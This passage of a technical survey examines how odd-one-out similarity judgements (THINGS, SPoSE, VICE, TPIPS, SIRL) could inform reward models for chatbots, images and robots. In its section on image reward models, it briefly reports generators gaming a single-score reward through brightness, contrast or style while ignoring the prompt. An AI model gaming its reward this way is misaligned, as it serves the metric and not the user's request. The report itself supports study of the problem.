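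These estimates only cover uncertainty from having few or noisy answers. If the choice rule is wrong, every subset can lead to the same wrong embedding, which will look very stable. Differences between people are even harder to isolate, because careless answers also raise uncertainty. Lohaus and colleagues simulated 50 observers with different perceptions and found that uncertainty grew as the observers diverged, but careless answers would have had the same effect. To find out whether other people would produce the same embedding, a developer should leave out whole people instead of single answers and compare embeddings from separate groups.

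### Which questions to ask

A developer with money for 6,000 answers could ask 6,000 different questions, or ask 2,000 questions three times each and take the majority answer. In simulations by Haghiri and colleagues, repetition helped slightly when there were 20 items and the error rate was 10% or 20%. With 100 items, or with more noise, new questions were better. Repeats are still useful for estimating the noise ceiling, so it makes sense to reserve a small share of the budget for them.

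Another option is to compare every item with a few fixed landmarks. In simulations, this predicted worse than asking random questions, except with so few answers that neither method did much better than guessing.

Adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers. Lohaus and colleagues began with 2,000 random answers about 200 items and repeatedly added answers to the 1,000 questions with the most uncertain outcomes, up to 10,000 answers. This improved prediction noticeably but not dramatically compared with random questions, and it did not improve classification or clustering of the items with the embedding. They recommend asking as many random questions as possible. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg report the same after their group spent years trying different strategies.

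The gains are modest partly because, as Lohaus and colleagues note, the d n log n lower bound applies even to actively chosen questions, so adaptive methods can reduce the constant but not the growth rate. Some of the most uncertain questions also compare two distances that are almost equal, so further answers to them add very little information. None of these tests measured rewards. An adaptive method that targeted distinctions likely to change a preference might do better than one that targeted uncertainty about similarity.

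### From a fixed list to new replies

All of these results concern a fixed list of items, each with its own point. By the rule of thumb, adding a 101st reply to a three-dimensional embedding takes about 17 more anchored comparisons. People can't answer that many questions about every new reply before the reward model scores it.

An encoder avoids this, but it changes what the developer has to learn. Suppose a language model already describes each reply with 1,000 numbers, and the encoder computes each of three coordinates as a weighted sum of them. Training must find 3,000 weights, however many replies there are. Placing replies directly means finding 300 coordinates for 100 replies and 300,000 for 100,000. So an encoder may need more answers than direct placement for a short list of replies, and far fewer for a long one. But the developer can't use d n log n to estimate how many answers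 the encoder needs, because that depends on how good the 1,000 numbers are and on how closely future replies resemble the ones people compared. More answers can't make up for information the 1,000 numbers lack, such as whether a reply is dangerous.

The bound assumes questions drawn from the whole list of replies, but it's natural to compare replies to the same prompt. With ten replies to each of ten prompts, only 1,200 of the 161,700 possible odd-one-out questions stay within one prompt. Asking only those would produce ten separate embeddings, and no answer would connect a reply about a deposit with one about medicine. The encoder would have to connect them through features the replies share, or the developer would have to ask people to compare replies across prompts, which may feel odd to them.

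The usual accuracy test also has to change. The experiments with distorted photographs held out some answers, but the images in those questions also appeared in the training answers. A developer who did the same with chatbot replies would learn how well the encoder fills in missing comparisons between replies in its training data. To test whether the encoder can place a new reply on the map, the developer has to keep all comparisons involving some replies out of training, and preferably all replies to some prompts.

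## Photographs of objects: 4.7 million answers

The best-known odd-one-out answers concern THINGS, a database of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.7 million answers from 12,340 online workers in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The researchers told workers to focus on the object but didn't tell them what would make one odd. A typical answer took just under three seconds. Workers earned ten cents for every 20 answers, so the researchers paid them about $27,600 for the 5.5 million answers originally collected. The researchers discarded the 15% that came from workers who clicked implausibly fast, answered very repetitively or reported more than three different ages.

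The 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible questions. The first release, which Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, had 1.46 million answers from about 5,300 workers, or 0.14% of the possible questions. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on that work, describes using so small a share as a gamble that could succeed only if people judge the objects on far fewer than 1,854 dimensions.

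### From clicks to dimensions

The researchers turned the answers into an embedding with SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), a method that *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* introduced. The training program starts by giving every object 90 random numbers, one for each possible dimension. For each recorded answer, it computes the three dot products and uses the odd-one-out rule to find the probability of what the worker chose. It then adjusts the numbers to solve

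$$\min_{X \ge 0}\; -\sum_{t} \log P(\text{answer}_t) + \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the value of object i on dimension f. The first term is small when the embedding makes the recorded answers probable. The second is a charge on the total of all the values, and the researchers set its weight, λ, by checking which setting best predicts answers they kept out of training. After training, they delete every dimension on which the objects have values close to zero.

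The penalty makes the embedding sparse, meaning that most objects have a value near zero on most dimensions. It also merges duplicate dimensions. Suppose two objects each have a value of 1 on two nearly identical dimensions. Together, these dimensions add 2 to the objects' similarity and 2 to each object's penalty. A single dimension with values of 1.41 adds the same similarity but only 1.41 to each object's penalty, so the program ends up using one dimension instead of two.

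No value can be negative, so each one is an amount of something, such as redness. Two objects become more similar only through properties they both have, so a shared lack of redness does not add to their similarity. The researchers also tried ordinary distances instead of dot products, and the predictions were slightly worse.

With the first 1.45 million answers, SPoSE kept 49 dimensions, and the median object had non-zero values on 14 of them. Some dimensions correspond to categories, such as animals, food and clothes. Others correspond to materials, such as metal and wood, or to purely visual qualities, such as being red. To check these interpretations, the researchers predicted each dimension from a list of 5,929 properties that other people had named for objects. The median correlation was 0.58, so the interpretations are reasonable summaries but don't cover everything a dimension contains.

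The dimensions suggest how people decide. If two objects belong to one category and the third doesn't, people usually pick the third. If all three are animals, people go by finer differences. If the objects have nothing obvious in common, the choice may depend on whether two of them are red or string-like. Three chatbot replies to the same prompt are most like the three animals, because they share a topic.

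The researchers also used the embedding to predict how typical an object is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a chicken). They averaged the positions of all the objects in a category and scored each object by its similarity to that average. This resembles scoring a chatbot reply by its similarity to replies that someone has already approved. The correlation with people's typicality ratings had a median of 0.55 across categories, and ranged from 0.69 for weapons to −0.14 for animals. Embeddings built from text did about as well, though they needed 300 dimensions or more. An embedding of similarity can therefore help predict another kind of judgement without further training, but its reliability varies enough that the predictions still need checking against people's ratings.

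### Would the same dimensions come out again?

SPoSE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same answers can produce different dimensions. Twelve runs produced between 47 and 50 dimensions each. Between any two runs, about 39 dimensions had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.8, so roughly one in five had no close match.

More answers produced more dimensions. Hebart and colleagues counted the dimensions at 14 sample sizes up to 1.4 million answers, fitted a curve that levels off, and predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million answers. The full dataset produced 66. According to the curve, the number would never rise much above 67.5, so they concluded that collecting more answers of the same kind was probably not worth the money. A developer could use the same method to decide when to stop collecting answers.

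Yet the additional answers did not improve overall accuracy, which was 64.6% with the smaller set and 64.1% with the larger one. They did produce finer distinctions, with separate dimensions for green things and plants replacing one that had mixed them, and a dessert dimension appearing beside the broader one for food. To test whether this mattered, Hebart and colleagues used eight existing sets of similarity ratings for objects within one category, such as animals or vehicles. The embedding from the larger set matched seven of the eight better, with an average gain in correlation of 0.04. Developers who compare replies to the same prompt would need this sort of distinction.

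The 66-dimension result isn't an independent replication of the 49-dimension one, though, because the larger set of answers includes the smaller one and the researchers picked the final embedding as the most reproducible of 72 runs. The result also doesn't show whether other people would produce the same dimensions. *VICE* warns that who answers may matter, since a chef might group foods differently from other people.

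### What VICE changed

SPoSE finds one best value for each object on each dimension. VICE instead estimates an average and a standard deviation, which makes it possible to distinguish a value that is probably zero from one that is small but real. Its starting assumption, based on the pattern of the SPoSE values, is that values either cluster tightly around zero or spread out widely. VICE keeps a dimension only if at least six objects have values that are above zero with high confidence. Training stops once the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the answers.

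The researchers ran both methods 20 times on three collections. The table gives the average number of dimensions and the average share that recurred in other runs with a correlation above 0.8.

| Items | VICE: dimensions | VICE: share that recurred | SPoSE: dimensions | SPoSE: share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 87% | 52 | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 77% | 22 | 72% |
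| 36 foods | 5 | 87% | 16 | 63% |

The improvement in reproducibility was statistically significant for the objects and foods but not for the adjectives. With all the answers about objects, the two methods predicted about equally well, at 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. With only 5% of the training answers, roughly 70,000, VICE did much better than SPoSE, which was only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, SPoSE's accuracy varied widely from run to run, while VICE's hardly varied. Most developers would start with samples of about this size or smaller, so they have good reason to prefer VICE.

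For the foods, VICE predicted the answers with 69.3% accuracy using 5 dimensions, and SPoSE with 69.8% accuracy using 16. Since such different embeddings predict the answers about equally well, we can't determine from the answers how many dimensions people actually use.

For 1,854 objects in 49 dimensions, the d n log n rule gives about 684,000 answers. The first release had about twice that number and the full release almost seven times as many, which fits with accuracy having levelled off by 1.46 million answers. The match is only rough, because the proof of the rule covers anchored triplets and distances between points, whereas SPoSE and VICE use dot products of non-negative values.

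*VICE* derives a separate bound for dot-product embeddings. With its suggested settings and 49 dimensions, a researcher would need about 7.3 million answers to guarantee, with near certainty, that the error rate on new questions is at most 10 percentage points above the error rate on the training answers. That is more than Hebart and colleagues collected and about a hundred times the sample from which VICE already made useful predictions, so the bound is far too cautious for deciding how many answers to collect.

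### A ceiling of 67%

To find the noise ceiling, the researchers put each of 1,000 questions to about 25 people and calculated how often people chose the most popular answer. The average was about 67% in the first release and 68% to 69% in later batches, compared with 33% for guessing. These figures are all slightly too high, for the same reason as the ceiling for the distorted landscapes. An accuracy of 64% is therefore close to the best that any model of the pooled answers could achieve.

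About a third of the answers go against the majority, which is discouraging for anyone who wants clean labels. But the workers who gave those answers weren't necessarily careless. *Human alignment of neural network representations* contrasts an easy question (cat, dog, candelabra) with an ambiguous one (knife, table, candelabra), where it's hard to call any answer wrong.

Asking more people the same question improves the labels only modestly. Suppose 67% of people favour one answer and the rest split evenly between the other two. One person's answer matches the majority view 67% of the time. Taking the most common of three people's answers, with ties broken at random, raises this to 78% but triples the cost.

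Much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. Workers who saw a question again after 16 to 20 others gave the same answer 86% of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat 86% as an upper limit because some workers may have remembered their first answer. The gap between 67% and 86% still suggests that individuals have their own habits, and the researchers recommend fitting models to individual participants. If some people sort chatbot replies by layout and others by content, a pooled embedding could describe neither group well.

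Noisy answers can still yield an accurate embedding. The SPoSE researchers chose 48 objects from different categories, collected answers to every possible question about them, and retrained the model without any question that contained two of those objects. The retrained model predicted only 59% of the individual answers. But when the researchers counted how often people grouped each pair of objects, the model's predicted similarities correlated with those counts at 0.90, because the noise averages out over the many questions that include each pair. So a developer who wants an embedding can use answers that would be too noisy to serve as right-or-wrong labels.

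### Training vision models on the answers

SPoSE and VICE have no encoder, so they can't place new objects. Researchers have tested whether existing neural networks for images can.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* took the most similar pair, by cosine, in each network's embedding and checked whether people had chosen the same pair. Across networks of many kinds, agreement with people was almost unrelated to accuracy at classifying photographs (a correlation of 0.099). A network's size and architecture also made little difference, but its training objective and training data made a considerable difference. Networks trained on images together with text agreed with people more often than networks trained on a standard set of labelled photographs.

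The researchers then used the odd-one-out rule and the human answers to fit a single matrix that reweights and mixes a network's features. This substantially improved accuracy on objects held out of training. It also improved agreement with two other datasets, for which people had arranged images on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The result supports using odd-one-out answers to train an encoder, since the matrix also helped with new images and a different task. The networks handled food and animals well but remained poor at some other distinctions, notably those involving sports equipment and royal objects.

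*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) went further with a method called AligNet. The researchers first adjusted one vision model, the teacher, to fit the THINGS answers. They then fine-tuned other models to reproduce the similarities that the teacher assigned to additional images, which people didn't have to compare. To test the results, they collected new human answers at three levels of abstraction.

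The fine-tuned models' agreement with people improved most on coarse comparisons. It also improved somewhat on fine-grained ones, which surprised the researchers because THINGS answers mostly reflect coarse categories. At another level of comparison, people agreed with each other 89.21% of the time, and the fine-tuned models scored even higher. This was possible because the researchers scored each model against the majority answer, which a model can match more often than an individual person does. Agreement among people depends a great deal on which three items they see, so the 67% agreement rate is not a fixed property of odd-one-out questions.

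The teacher model is the most interesting part of this design for reward modeling, because a developer could fit one to a limited number of human answers about replies and then use it to judge millions more. Every student model would also learn the teacher's mistakes, such as judging replies mostly by layout if the original workers had done so.

Brain scans may offer another way to learn an embedding like this. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, trained vision models to match patterns in brain scans and used the THINGS answers only as a test. Accuracy on that test rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, still well below the 64% for embeddings fitted directly to the answers. Scanning brains is also unlikely to cost less than collecting answers.

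### Language models in place of people

If a language model gave the same answers as people, a developer wouldn't have to pay people to answer. Studdiford and colleagues tested this with the 77 models described earlier. They fitted an embedding to each model's answers and measured how much of the human embedding it could reproduce after rotation, scaling and shifting. Models tuned to follow instructions reproduced the human embedding significantly better than models without such tuning, while the number of parameters had limited influence. They repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words. The largest model they tested had 42 billion parameters, so the results don't necessarily extend to the strongest current systems.

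*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicted human answers from the internal states of LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, instead of asking it the questions. The model was given a list of descriptions paired with the words they define, followed by the description of a THINGS object. Its internal state just before naming the object served as the object's embedding. With 48 example pairs, similarities between these embeddings predicted 52.4% of the human answers, compared with 43.5% for a standard set of word embeddings. The model's score was a little over halfway between guessing and the noise ceiling.

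Part of the shortfall may arise because people saw a particular photograph while the model had only text. A description of a mug doesn't show that the mug in the photograph is red. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* offers human data that would suit language models better, with 1.3 million odd-one-out answers about 1,388 nouns. These answers yielded 50 dimensions, so people evidently draw many distinctions without seeing a picture.

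These results suggest that language models could plausibly provide rough similarity judgements, but 52% is too low for them to replace people. Using them also risks circularity. Developers often tune chatbots on human preferences, so a chatbot's judgements about which replies are alike may already reflect an earlier reward model. Training a new reward model on those judgements could carry over old biases that look like new evidence.

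### Looking for good and bad

The THINGS workers judged how alike objects were and were not asked which was better, safer or more pleasant. Any embedding dimension for these qualities is therefore a by-product of similarity judgements. The example object dimensions in the SPoSE and VICE papers concern categories, functions, materials and colours. The dimension for royal objects may partly reflect value, but crowns and thrones also share a history and often contain gold.

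*Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same approach to 600 photographs of materials, using 1.8 million answers. It found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", and many of them describe texture or how a surface reflects light. The dimensions depend heavily on which items people compare, and photographs of objects and materials give people little reason to think about right and wrong.

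*VICE* did find an evaluative dimension in its adjective data. One of the four examples it gives is "negative valence", which covers words with unpleasant meanings. So odd-one-out answers can separate good from bad even when nobody is asked which items are better, at least for words whose meaning is partly an evaluation. Chatbot replies probably fall somewhere between adjectives and photographs of mugs, because a harmful reply doesn't always contain harmful-sounding words.

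Because SPoSE and VICE use only non-negative values, they can't place good at one end of a dimension and bad at the other, so they would need one dimension for unpleasantness and another for pleasantness. A dimension that groups unpleasant adjectives together shows that people notice unpleasantness, but not how much weight they would give it when choosing between two replies. Researchers could measure that weight by asking people how much they like the same items and testing how well the embedding predicts the ratings, as the SPoSE researchers did with typicality.

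## AI-generated images: naming the aspect to be compared

The THINGS workers decided for themselves what made an object odd. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) instead told people which aspect to compare, such as colour, pose or lighting. They collected about a million answers and trained an encoder on them. Each question used three AI-generated images made from variations on one prompt, so the task is closer to comparing a chatbot's replies than the THINGS task is.

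### Making three images that differ in several ways

Naming an aspect is only useful if different aspects lead to different answers. Among three images picked at random from a large collection, one often stands out in every respect, while three images generated from the same prompt tend to be too alike. To avoid both problems, Wang and colleagues had a small language model rewrite an existing image prompt as three versions that differed in five to seven visual factors. For each factor, two versions were supposed to match and the third to differ clearly. They also instructed the model to make each version the odd one out for some of the factors. An image generator then turned the three versions into pictures.

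The instructions include an example with three pictures of a golden retriever in a park. In the first, the dog lies in tall grass. The second has overcast light and a low camera angle, and the third has autumn trees and a blurred background. It's hard to say which picture is the odd one out overall, but easy if the question is about the dog's pose.

The first list of aspects came from the language model's plan. Image generators don't follow prompts exactly, so a second model, GPT-5.2, checked the finished pictures, dropped aspects that didn't visibly vary and added others that did. People then dragged a label for each aspect onto whichever of the three pictures they found odd in that respect, or into a "can't tell" bin. In a separate question, they chose the picture that looked most different overall. Some questions were checks in which two of the three pictures were identical, and the researchers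 excluded sessions in which people failed them.

The dataset pairs 24,342 triplets with aspects to make 257,391 questions, an average of more than ten per triplet. Five people answered each question, giving 1,044,495 votes, excluding "can't tell" answers.

According to the main text, the researchers dropped any aspect that at least three of the five people couldn't judge, but according to the appendix, they applied this filter only to the test questions. The vote counts fit the appendix, averaging 4.0 per combination in the training set and 4.7 in the test set. So people answered "can't tell" about 20% of the time in training questions, but only about 6% of the time in the test questions that remained. The test scores are therefore weak evidence of how the encoder handles aspects that people find hard to judge.

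### Training on votes instead of winners

Wang and colleagues used the odd-one-out rule with cosine similarities and a temperature, but made each similarity depend on the named aspect. If $y_k$ is the share of votes for picture k and $p_k$ the probability the model gives it, the penalty for one question is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} y_k \log p_k$$

Suppose three people pick the first picture and two pick the second. A model that predicts 60% and 40% gets a penalty of 0.67, while one that predicts 98% for the first picture and 1% for each of the others gets a penalty of 1.85. If the researchers had kept only the majority's choice, the penalties would be 0.51 and 0.02, and training would push the model towards near certainty on a question on which people disagreed.

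The model also learns from the size of the split how far apart the similarities should be. At the temperature of 0.05 used for the main models, a three-to-two split corresponds to a difference of 0.02 between two cosines, and a four-to-one split to one of 0.07.

One weakness is that vote shares don't show how many people voted. If four people can't tell and the fifth picks the first picture, that picture gets 100% of the vote, just as if all five had chosen it. The unfiltered training data probably contain some cases like this.

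In the earlier *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) asked people anchored triplets about generated images. They wanted instinctive judgements that everyone shares, so they started with 100,000 triplets and, over ten rounds, kept only those with unanimous votes. This left 20,019 triplets with at least six votes each. Their similarity model, also called DreamSim, matched people on 96.2% of the held-out triplets, but these were all questions on which people already agreed. For a reward model, discarding contested questions would be risky, since some may be contested because people's values differ.

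### How much the named aspect helped

Wang and colleagues built their model, TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity), by fine-tuning an open model that takes both pictures and text. In the simplest version, the model receives one picture and an instruction naming the aspect, and computes an embedding. The same picture therefore has a different embedding for pose than for lighting. A second version processes two pictures together before computing their similarity.

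The table gives the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the model's answer. Guessing would score 33% on odd-one-out questions and 50% on the two-candidate questions, which come from a second dataset.

| Model | Odd-one-out, all questions | Odd-one-out, "overall" only | Two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, an older metric that compares small patches | 46.2 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
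| DreamSim | 50.5 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4, rating each pair from 0 to 10 | 55.5 | – | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating each pair from 0 to 10 | 58.4 | – | 70.7 |
| TPIPS's base model, before fine-tuning | 58.3 | 60.1 | 73.5 |
| TPIPS, pictures embedded separately | 64.1 | 66.5 | 77.9 |
| TPIPS, pictures read together | 64.7 | – | 79.3 |

DreamSim comes within 1.4 points of TPIPS on the "overall" questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the full set, where most questions name an aspect, it is about 14 points behind. DreamSim can't take the named aspect into account, so it gives the same answer whether the question concerns pose or lighting. In the golden retriever example, it could be right on only two of the six planned aspects. The researchers deliberately built triplets in which the aspects conflict, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary images.

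The general models did worse than TPIPS even though they can read the name of the aspect, partly because they were given only two pictures at a time. When the researchers showed them all three and asked for the odd one out, Gemini's score rose to 62.0% and GPT-5.4's to 57.6%.

A version of TPIPS that took all three pictures as input reached 65.0%, barely above the 64.7% for the version that compares pictures in pairs. So when the question names an aspect, the third picture may have little effect on how similar the other two seem, although the two versions started from different base models.

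For comparison with people, Wang and colleagues calculated that two votes drawn at random from the same question would match 67.5% of the time. A model can score higher than this, so the figure is not a ceiling like the 67% noise ceiling for THINGS. If votes split four to one, for example, two random draws match 68% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice agrees with 80% of the votes. The 67.5% also overstates how often two different people agree, because the same vote can be drawn twice. Correcting for this gives roughly 59%, so TPIPS probably agrees with a random annotator more often than another annotator does. TPIPS may still be able to improve by more than the 2.8-point gap.

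The researchers averaged this figure over all the questions, so we don't know whether people agree more when the question names an aspect. That would be useful to know before paying people to answer such questions about chatbot replies.

TPIPS needed far fewer votes than the researchers collected. The version that embeds pictures separately scored 62.8% with a fifth of the training data, or about 188,000 votes, and 64.0% with three fifths. The full set added only 0.1 points. The test triplets were not in the training data, so these scores reflect how well the encoder handles new triplets. But the base model could already compare images fairly well, so a developer who starts with a weaker model might need more votes.

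Naming an aspect doesn't fully isolate it. When TPIPS compared images to a picture of two ducks by number of objects, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things, though it gave a much lower score to a picture with a different number of ducks. Similarly, a chatbot encoder instructed to compare correctness could still partly compare tone.

### Outputs from 17 other algorithms

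To test whether TPIPS works on images unlike those it was trained on, Wang and colleagues applied it to outputs from 17 algorithms that edit photographs, combine a person with a new background, render a scene from a new angle or build a 3D object from one picture. Each task has a reference image, usually the photograph the algorithm started from. People saw the reference and two outputs, and chose the output more like the reference in a named aspect. An odd-one-out question might not have shown which output was closer, because people could have picked the reference as the odd one.

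This second dataset has 1,127 triplets, 4,771 combinations of a triplet and an aspect, and 16,249 votes. The researchers removed ties and did not ask an "overall" question. Two random votes matched about 89% of the time. The best version of TPIPS was 10 points below that level, and its base model was 15.8 points below. Fine-tuning on odd-one-out answers therefore helped with a different question about different images.

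An example in *tpips 2afc*, the published version of the second dataset, shows that an edit can be more similar to the original without being better. The instruction was to replace a photograph's background with a modern office, and one of the two edits received 80% of the votes for having a background more like the original. Since the user wanted a new background, this similarity counts against the edit. Similarity would normally count in an edit's favour on aspects that the instruction didn't ask to change, such as the surface of a wooden table.

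A developer could try to score an edit by adding the similarities on aspects that should stay the same and subtracting those on aspects that should change. This would require the instruction as well as the similarity judgements. Even then, the score wouldn't be enough, because an edit that replaced the background with a beach would score as well as one that replaced it with an office, whichever the instruction asked for.

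Comparing the edit with a picture of a suitable office might help. Wang and colleagues did something similar in image search by adding up similarities to different examples. One search combined the subject of a painting of two seated people with the brushwork of a Monet, and found Impressionist paintings of two seated people. Their method resembles a reward based on closeness to approved examples, but with a separate example for each aspect.

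### Image reward models ask which picture is better

Models that score image quality learn from judgements of how good images are. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which yielded 136,892 pairwise preferences. A reward model trained on these preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss correctly predicted 65.1% of preferences on new prompts, about the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other.

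*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that scoring images one at a time assumes a preference between two images depends only on the quality of each, not on an interaction between them. TPIPS can't score a single image unless someone chooses a fixed second image to compare it with.

Questions about which image is better can also name an aspect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people judge 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, quality of detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Three annotators scored both images in each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences and averaged them. Averaging votes and naming aspects are therefore not advantages unique to odd-one-out questions. If a developer already knows that detail matters,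 it's simpler to ask which image has better detail, since the answer also shows which kind of detail people prefer.

Odd-one-out questions are more useful for aspects such as pose or lighting, where no option is better in general. They could help an encoder represent these aspects, and preferences could then show which pose or lighting suits which prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest using their metric as feedback for training image models, but did not test whether it improves a reward model's predictions.

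Such features might address a problem developers have with single-score reward models. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that compressing many preferences into one number lets an image generator raise its score through brightness, contrast or style while ignoring parts of the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million pairs of votes. The model captures overall preference but doesn't explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt, so the researchers added separate scores for requested content and unwanted additions, along with a penalty for tricks that raise the reward. These scores and the penalty check for particular successes and failures, which similarity alone can't do.

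Evidence from another image model also favours questions whose answers give more direct information about quality. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares a reward model trained on pairwise preferences with one trained on ratings from 1 to 5. The rating-based model led to better-looking images with fewer artefacts. The report attributes this to ratings recording how good an image is, while a preference records only which image is better. An odd-one-out answer records neither. This was one comparison, focused on aesthetics and texture, but it gives developers a reason to test odd-one-out answers alongside ratings or preferences before using them as a substitute.

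### If the named aspect were "harmful"

The *TPIPS interactive demo* gives a similarity score for any aspect a user types, including "harmful". But the training aspects came from models instructed to name visible differences such as colour, material and camera angle, so a score for "harmful" might reflect blood or dark lighting instead of harm. Wang and colleagues report no test of an aspect like this.

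Naming the aspect in the question would at least keep people from choosing by layout or colour. Suppose a publisher needs a picture of a wolf for a children's book, and the generator produces a sleeping wolf, a howling wolf and a wolf tearing at a bloody deer. If asked which picture differs most from the others in how appropriate it is, most people would probably pick the third. Such answers are more relevant to a reward model, but as with the medical replies, the odd one out could just as easily be the only acceptable one. People would also need to know what the picture is for, because the bloody scene might be fine in a biology textbook.

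The "can't tell" option would become harder to interpret if the question were about harm. For lighting, it mostly means that people can't see a clear difference, but for harm it could mean that all three pictures are harmless or equally bad, or that the person doesn't know enough to judge. For example, a picture might contain a symbol that only two of five annotators recognise as a threat. If the other three answer "can't tell", the test filter deletes the question. The unfiltered training data would keep it, but the two remaining votes would look like unanimous agreement. A developer would need separate options for "no difference" and "I don't know", and would have to keep the vote counts.

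Vote shares would also need more care. A three-to-two split about lighting may just mean that the difference is small, while the same split about harm could come from two groups that each hold a firm view. Training on the shares preserves the disagreement but loses who was on which side, so the developer would have to record that separately.

Existing image reward models are trained on answers to more direct questions about harm. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate images for harmlessness before ranking them. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a reward model whose safety component learns from images labelled safe or unsafe. Neither method tests whether people can judge how similar images are in harmfulness. Researchers could test this with such labelled images by asking people which of three differs most from the others in harmfulness,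 then checking whether the resulting embedding separates the safe images from the unsafe ones. Even if it did, the embedding would be worth the extra effort only if it also captured differences in degree that the labels miss.

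## Robot movements: asking which two are alike

Wang and colleagues trained an image encoder on odd-one-out answers but did not train a reward model on top of it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "similarity-based implicit representation learning", trained both an encoder and a reward model for robot movements. People picked the two most similar of three movements, and their answers trained the encoder. Pairwise preferences then trained the reward model, which used the encoder's output.

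The paper's example is a home robot that carries coffee to the table. On some days its owner wants it to hold a favourite mug low, so that the mug survives a slip. On other days steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, and the robot should stay well above the table. The two rewards differ, but both depend on height. A robot that already has height as a feature should need only a few preferences to learn what its owner wants on a given day.

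A robot that learns from preferences alone can miss some of these features. It learns nothing about height, for example, from someone who worries only about the laptop on the table. People could also teach the robot one feature at a time, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that people can always break down what matters to them into separate features. They expected similarity judgements to reflect all the relevant features without anyone having to list them.

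### Training the encoder with a triplet loss

Suppose someone picks movements A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C. Let φ be the encoder, and let $d(A,B) = \lVert \phi(A) - \phi(B) \rVert^2$ be the squared distance between two movements in the embedding. The penalty for this answer is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha\big) + \max\big(0,\; d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha\big)$$

where α is a margin by which A and B have to be closer to each other than either is to C. The training program adds up the penalties for all the answers and adjusts the encoder to lower the total.

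For example, suppose α is 1 and the squared distances are 2 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 2.5 between B and C. The first half of the penalty is zero, because A is closer to B than to C by more than the margin. The second half is 0.5, because B is closer to A than to C by only 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin. Training will therefore move B towards A or away from C.

Each half is a triplet loss, a common penalty in machine learning that compares a reference item, called the anchor, with one item that should be close to it and one that should be far away. Often a program decides which item should be close. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, describes a version in which the close item is an altered copy of the anchor. In SIRL, people decide. Their answers don't identify an anchor, so the loss uses A as the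 anchor in one half and B in the other. If only A were the anchor, the encoder could contradict the answer by placing B closer to C than to A, without any penalty.

Unlike the odd-one-out rule, the triplet loss doesn't predict the probability of each answer, and it makes poor use of disagreement. If people are split between two answers to a question, the average penalty for that question, taken on its own, is lowest when the two squared distances differ by exactly α, whether the majority is 60% or 95%. Training on vote shares, as Wang and colleagues did, would give the 95% majority a larger difference than the 60% majority.

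### Adding the reward

Bobu and colleagues trained the reward by showing people two movements at a time and asking which they preferred. They added new network layers on top of the encoder and fitted them to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. The preference answers also show whether high or low is better, which similarity answers can't.

SIRL's encoder stayed fixed during reward training because the method predicted preferences better that way. All the alternatives tested did better when the preferences could also change the encoder. A fixed encoder probably protects the reward from accidental patterns in a small number of preferences, but it also prevents the preferences from adding a feature that the similarity answers missed.

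### Two simulated robots

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL in two simulated environments, with a program answering in place of a person. One was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Nineteen numbers describe each movement in the grid, and the four features that matter are the distances to the three objects and the angle at which the robot holds its cup. The other was a robot arm at a table with a laptop and a person, where each movement takes 2,037 numbers to describe. The features that matter there are the arm's height above the table, its distances from the laptop and the person, and whether it holds things upright.

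The program answered similarity questions by computing the four features and picking the two movements with the closest values. It answered preference questions by computing a reward, a weighted sum of the same features. The encoders received only the raw description of each movement and had to reduce it to six numbers. The researchers compared several ways of training the encoders. Every method that used answers received the same number of them, N, which was between 100 and 1,000.

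| Encoder | What trained it |
|---|---|
| SIRL | N odd-one-out answers |
| Variational autoencoder | compressing and reconstructing movements, with no answers |
| One person's preferences | N pairwise preferences from a simulated person who weighs all four features equally |
| Several people's preferences | N pairwise preferences divided among 10 or 50 simulated people |
| Random | nothing |

One test measured how well a weighted sum of the encoder's six numbers predicted the four true features. Another measured how well a reward model built on the encoder predicted new preferences. For the second test, the researchers drew 20 new rewards and trained a model for each on 10 to 190 preferences.

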